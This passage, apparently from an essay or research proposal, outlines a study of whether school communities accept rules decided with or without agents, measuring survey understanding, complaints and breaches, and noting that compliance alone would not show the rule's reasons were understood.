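Researchers would then survey everyone at each school, focusing on those who had taken no part and those who had wanted a different rule. They would ask whether people accepted the rule and whether they could explain the main argument for it. Over the following year, they would count complaints, breaches and attempts to reopen the question, since how people act on a rule they dislike is better evidence of acceptance than their survey answers. Half the schools in each group could publish the reasons for their rule along with the rule, to test whether explanations affect acceptance.

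Such a study could show how readily people accept decisions by agents, but compliance alone wouldn't show that the agents had given people a reason to comply. Parents who had wanted a different rule might comply just as often in the schools that used agents as in those that didn't, yet be unable to say why the rule had won.
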